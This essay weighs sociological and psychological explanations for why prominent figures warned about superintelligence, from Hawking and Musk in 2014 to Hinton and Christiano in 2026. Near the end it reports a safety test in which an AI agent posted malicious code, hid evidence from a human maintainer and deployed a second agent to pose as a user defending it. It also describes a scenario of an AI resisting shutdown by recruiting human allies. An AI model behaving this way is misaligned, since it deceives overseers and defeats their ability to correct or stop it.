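The speakers would have said they were worried because machines were improving quickly and the argument for worrying was sound. The timing fits this explanation. Good's argument had been in print since 1965, so it can't by itself explain why the alarm came in 2014. But deep learning began to work well in 2012, Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Hawking and Musk both spoke up within the year. Musk had invested in DeepMind and had probably seen more of its progress than most outsiders. Kissinger's interest began with a program that had taught itself to play Go.

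Progress in AI doesn't fully explain the alarm, because some people saw the same progress and stayed calm. Brooks, Ng and Zuckerberg knew at least as much about the technology as Musk did. By 2014 they had all seen mostly a large improvement in image and speech recognition, which was still several uncertain steps from a machine that redesigns itself. A sensible person could have responded to that evidence by worrying or by waiting. So progress explains when the alarm began better than who raised it. It also doesn't explain why Musk talked about demons while Gates, who agreed with him, did not.

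### A small circle of institutes and donors

Several of the alarmed people had been listening to one another. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in the sociology of technology, Galanos (2023) points out that Bostrom belonged to many of the new institutes. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, belonged to the Leverhulme Centre, and was a scientific adviser to both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

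Hawking advised one of these institutes and opened another, Musk gave money to a third, and both Musk and Gates praised Bostrom's book.

If this circle explains the alarm, its members should share an argument, and outsiders should worry about something else. The cases fit rather well. Hawking, Musk and Gates all feared roughly what Bostrom feared. Kissinger and Harari, who came to the subject by other routes (Kissinger through his friend Schmidt), had different fears.

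The circle also makes the agreement between Hawking, Musk and Gates less impressive, because the three men were to some extent passing on a single argument rather than each reaching it independently.

But people also join a circle because they are already worried. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter five months before he gave the Future of Life Institute any money. The evidence is also fairly thin, mostly overlapping names on boards and donor lists. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, recommends research into the links between these people and into the origins and purposes of the institutes, but doesn't claim to have done it.

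### Experts outside their field

Galanos's 2019 article is mainly about the press. Galanos uses the term "expanding experts" for people like Hawking and Musk, who have undoubted expertise in one field that newspapers treat as if it covered another. Galanos started from existing research on how expertise works, compiled a chronology of the warnings between 2014 and 2018, and then looked for their influence in policy documents from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos concludes that the warnings systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, while people with expertise in AI were largely absent from the debate.

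If Galanos is right, a famous name should bring a warning more attention regardless of who else signed it. For example, the headlines about Hawking's 2014 article named him but not his co-author Russell, who actually worked on AI. Kissinger is a weaker example because he told his readers that he lacked technical competence, but his name must still have helped his essay reach the defence secretary.

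The claims about policy are more doubtful. In October 2016, a House of Commons committee, the European Parliament and the White House each issued a document calling for close attention to the ethics and law of AI, including the possibility of people losing control of it. In the 2023 thesis, Galanos found that the three bodies had consulted very few AI specialists, and saw in the documents the influence of prestigious commentators with little or no expertise.

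The American document is a bad example of a government following a famous person's warning. The White House prepared it after a series of public workshops, including one at Carnegie Mellon University, a centre of AI research. It discussed the fear of superintelligence but advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

Galanos also found it suspicious that three governments had published such similar documents in the same month. Cath and colleagues thought the three had probably worked independently and were all responding to the revival of the field. That seems more likely, because AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol that March was widely reported and officials in all three governments had probably heard about it.

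Galanos thinks governments soon began to consult more experts, whatever influence the commentators had. The European Union set up an expert group on AI, and a House of Lords committee held an inquiry. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and thirty more countries had followed by the end of 2020.

The thesis also suggests that researchers were partly responsible for their own absence. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, most of them between 2017 and 2019. They agreed that policymakers seldom involved people like them, but showed little interest in taking part.

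Galanos judges expertise rather narrowly. A later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge". This is a good reason to distrust their predictions of when AGI will arrive. It matters less for questions such as whether competing companies will skip safety checks, on which Musk had as much experience as any programmer.

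In another talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) called the data behind Bostrom's book suspicious because of doubts about the expertise involved. If Galanos meant Bostrom's survey, the criticism is fair, since most responses came from people at a few specialised conferences. But the five steps of Bostrom's argument do not depend on the survey.

The idea of the expanding expert explains why millions of people heard that Hawking was worried, but not why he was worried.

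### The fear of being outranked

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, offered a less flattering explanation in *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016. She wrote that the people talking loudest about superintelligence were "affluent white men", and suggested that for them the biggest threat might be "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", because nothing else was above them. People who already faced discrimination, she argued, had more immediate problems, such as biased software in workplaces and courts.

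Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre added historical background. *Intelligence* (Cave, 2017) begins with the 11-Plus, the intelligence test that decided which kind of secondary school an English child could attend. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) goes back to ancient Greece, where Plato wanted philosophers to rule and Aristotle used differences in the ability to reason to defend the existing order, in which men ruled women and masters owned slaves.

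According to Cave, Christian Europe cared more about piety and inheritance, but Aristotle's argument became useful again when Europeans needed a justification for their colonies. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was inherited. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Carl Brigham used intelligence tests of 1.75 million American soldiers to rank races, then created the first version of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

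Cave thinks people brought up with this history have absorbed the idea that the more intelligent are entitled to rule. A machine more intelligent than its makers would then have a better claim to rule than they do. The traditional elite would have to hand over their privileges or give up the idea that justified them. Cave suggests that other people might be less concerned, because people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

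Hawking's comparison with aliens and Kissinger's with the Incas fit this explanation well. Both men described AI as something like a conquest, with people like themselves on the losing side. Hawking's 2014 article also claimed that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave considers this false, since industry, kindness and good judgement also contributed.

Crawford's explanation is less useful for predicting who will be afraid. Brooks, Pinker, Etzioni and Zuckerberg were also successful, affluent white men with a reputation for cleverness, and they thought the fear was silly, so the explanation can't account for why such men disagreed. In the American survey of 2018, women were also less keen than men on superhuman AI, which one would not expect if the fear belonged mainly to those at the top. Crawford may be right about who was loudest, but that depends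 partly on whom reporters choose to call.

Cave's account also doesn't describe Bostrom's fear very well. The paperclip maker has no belief about who deserves to be in charge, and it has no use for the subjects that a machine that believed in its right to rule would want.

Crawford also claimed that worrying about superintelligence distracted from the harm AI was already doing. In the American newspapers that Chuan and colleagues studied, coverage of threats and coverage of ethics both grew in 2018, which is a small piece of evidence against this claim.

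### A devil in their own image

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought that Silicon Valley was afraid of itself. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from an example Musk gave to Vanity Fair, in which an AI whose task is to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang compares this AI to a technology start-up, which also pursues its goal single-mindedly, grows exponentially, crushes its competitors and ignores the damage.

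Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve any problem yet never considered whether their plan was a good idea. They lacked what psychologists call "insight", the ability to examine one's own behaviour. Then he realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them may have plenty, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", though he accepted that their fear was probably genuine.

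If Chiang is right that ruthless businessmen see themselves in AI, the most aggressive of them should be the most afraid. Musk fits well, since he feared DeepMind's ambitions and then alarmed his co-founders with his own. But Zuckerberg is a serious problem for the theory. Facebook's motto had been "Move fast and break things", and Chiang uses the company as an example of the behaviour he is describing, yet he notes that Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent" about AI. Chiang mentions this to show that the warnings were not a deliberate distraction from what the companies were doing, but it counts just as much against his own theory.

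The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the essay a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. One of his objections was that the worry began with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought had been living in Chicago, and that Silicon Valley took it up late. He could have gone further back, to Good in Britain and Wiener in Massachusetts. Wiener's bottle factory example has the same moral as the strawberry fields and predates the name "Silicon Valley".

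Alexander's other objection was that anyone can find resemblances like Chiang's anywhere. He suggested that Einstein, a star who drew money away from the humanities, might have been projecting when his theory implied that some stars swallow everything around them. He also described a clumsy listener who hears a patient say that her husband hates their children, decides that she must secretly hate them herself, and is then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. He added that many Hollywood celebrities worry about climate change and that bad things happen in Hollywood, but nobody can work out the effect of carbon dioxide from that.

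Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, and that Chiang was really using AI to write about capitalism. This reading has some merit. Chiang later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. But in the 2017 essay he also says that the fear of superintelligence does not "reflect a real threat", and his comparison with start-ups can't establish that.

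Chiang's one argument about the machines themselves is that "superintelligence" is so vague that people could equally well imagine a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that a machine whose only goal was proving theorems would have a reason to turn people's atoms into more of its own brain. This is the instrumental convergence argument again, which Chiang doesn't address.

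### Old stories about the end of the world

In 2015 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told The New Yorker that the argument over AI was not an honest conversation. "People think it is about technology, but it is really about religion," he said. Cegłowski made the same criticism at greater length.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied this through fieldwork. She attended a two-day conference at an old British university for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome suffering and death. She also read LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. She found the people at the conference hopeful. One speaker wanted to adjust people from birth to make them happier, and the attendees expected humanity's future to lie among the stars. Singler compared this to the Christian apocalypse, in which God creates a perfect world and gives the righteous new bodies. When she suggested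 to the organisers that they sounded religious, they strongly denied it.

She found despair on LessWrong, where a user called Roko had argued in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped build it. It could punish even the dead by running simulations of them. Some forum members said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school. Yudkowsky said the post had done some readers psychological harm and banned the subject, which made it famous.

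Singler also has an explanation that doesn't involve religion. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people find things dirty when they are in the wrong place, such as soil on a dinner table. Singler thinks AI makes people anxious because it seems to be a mind in the wrong place.

Some of the famous warnings sound religious. Musk spoke of AI as a demon, and Hawking said it could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, which resembles a choice between heaven and hell. Singler notes that a prophecy usually comes with a call to act, and both men called for action. Kissinger's warning fits this pattern less well. He described a long decline with no doomsday, and he feared losing the age that had replaced religious doctrine with reason.

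Almost any warning of a great danger fits this pattern. People who warn about nuclear war or climate change also describe a terrible future, find signs of it in the present, blame human failings and ask their listeners to change. The resemblance may explain why such stories are easy to tell and remember, but we can't use it to pick out the false ones, and Singler doesn't try to. She thinks that checking whether a prophecy comes true misses what we can learn from it about the people who believe it. Her evidence also comes from a conference of about sixty people and an internet forum, so it applies more to enthusiasts than to Hawking or Gates.

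### Money, attention and influence

Some people accused Roko of inventing his vengeful machine to raise money for AI research. Others have said much the same about speculation on AI in general. Grba (2026), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, writes that it is partly driven by "opportunistic temptations to exploit the economic and sociopolitical turmoil around AI". Crawford noted in 2016 that the warnings attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences.

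The institutes gained from the alarm, most obviously the Future of Life Institute, but most of the famous speakers had little to gain from frightening people. Hawking already had plenty of attention. Gates was already one of the richest people in the world and proposed nothing that could have made him richer. Musk paid for other people's research, and his private emails suggest that he meant what he said, though he also wanted to own the technology he feared.

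Kissinger's case is harder to judge. The essay made him relevant to a new generation of officials and led to two books, but a former secretary of state could get invited to conferences without it. Such people may want influence more than money. *Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, studies the public statements of influential technology commentators and treats AI as a political concept that people use to mobilise others. People can do this sincerely or cynically.

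Optimism also attracts money. Many of the AI specialists Galanos interviewed admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funding. If Musk's fears are suspect because fear attracts money, a researcher's promise to cure cancer in a grant application is equally suspect.

### The warnings since 2023

Most of these explanations date from a time when the best-known alarmists came from outside AI, so it was natural to look for faults in the alarmists themselves. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose students' network had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei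 of Anthropic also signed. According to New Humanist, Hinton has since estimated a 10% risk that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years if governments do not regulate it strongly.

In November 2026 Hinton appeared in Toronto with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people could no more stop them than one private citizen could stop the American military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

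Christiano also had an example, which Hawking lacked. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and set up a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the code was reasonable. The agent had no wish to dominate anyone, but a person stood between it and its goal, which is the situation Bostrom's argument describes.

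These warnings most weaken the idea that the fear comes from people who don't understand the technology, because Hinton and Christiano are experts in AI itself. Galanos has responded by treating Hinton as a participant in a struggle over what "AI" means. Specialists in neural networks once avoided the label, and Galanos argues that Hinton's return to it helped lead the public to equate neural networks with AI. That may describe his influence well. But if a lack of experts is a reason to doubt a warning, experts' support should remove some of that doubt, and Galanos's new account doesn't allow for this.

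Famous names still influence audiences, however. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the campaign group's meetings with British politicians and recommends showing them the 2023 statement, then the list of people who signed it. The politicians become more receptive as they read the names, and sometimes one remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates," although Gates is famous for selling software and the list includes some of the world's leading AI researchers.

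Chiang's explanation also looks weaker, because neither Hinton nor Christiano has much in common with a start-up founder who wants to crush his competitors. Hinton spent much of his career in universities, and Christiano founded a nonprofit research centre.

Cave's explanation is harder to test this way, since both men owe their standing to their intelligence. But Hinton told the Toronto audience that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. If he were simply afraid of being outranked, the prospect should have bothered him decades ago. He now thinks superintelligence is much closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to control it.

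It is reasonable to suspect a financial motive behind some people's warnings but not others'. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement went on building more powerful systems, and warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. A financial motive is less likely for Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Stopping would cost OpenAI a great deal. It would probably also bring more attention to Christiano's own field of safety research, but someone who only wanted attention could have made a less awkward request.

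The small-circle explanation partly holds up. Christiano is hardly independent of the circle, since he once led safety research at OpenAI, which Altman and Musk founded because they had many of the same worries. Hinton is more independent. He signed the 2015 open letter, but he came to the subject by building neural networks rather than by reading Bostrom. The warnings also still fit the religious pattern, but that doesn't show whether they were right, because true and false warnings would both fit it.

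The simplest explanation, that people saw real progress and found the argument convincing, has since gained the most support. If it is right, more researchers should become worried as AI improves, and some eminent ones have. The argument has hardly changed. Hinton said in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things, and Pinker had written almost the same sentence in 2015 as a reason not to worry.

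Hawking and Musk may still have lacked good grounds for alarm in 2014. Hinton knew far more than either of them about neural networks, and he was not yet predicting a takeover. People can raise an alarm early because they foresee more than others or because they frighten easily, and the dates Musk gave suggest that being easily frightened had a good deal to do with his warnings. Hinton and Christiano may also turn out to be wrong, and Grace's surveys suggest they are more worried than most of their colleagues.

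Christiano also said that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit their quarrels, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. Chiang had told his readers to worry about Google instead of superintelligence, but in this scenario they would not know which of the two they were dealing with.
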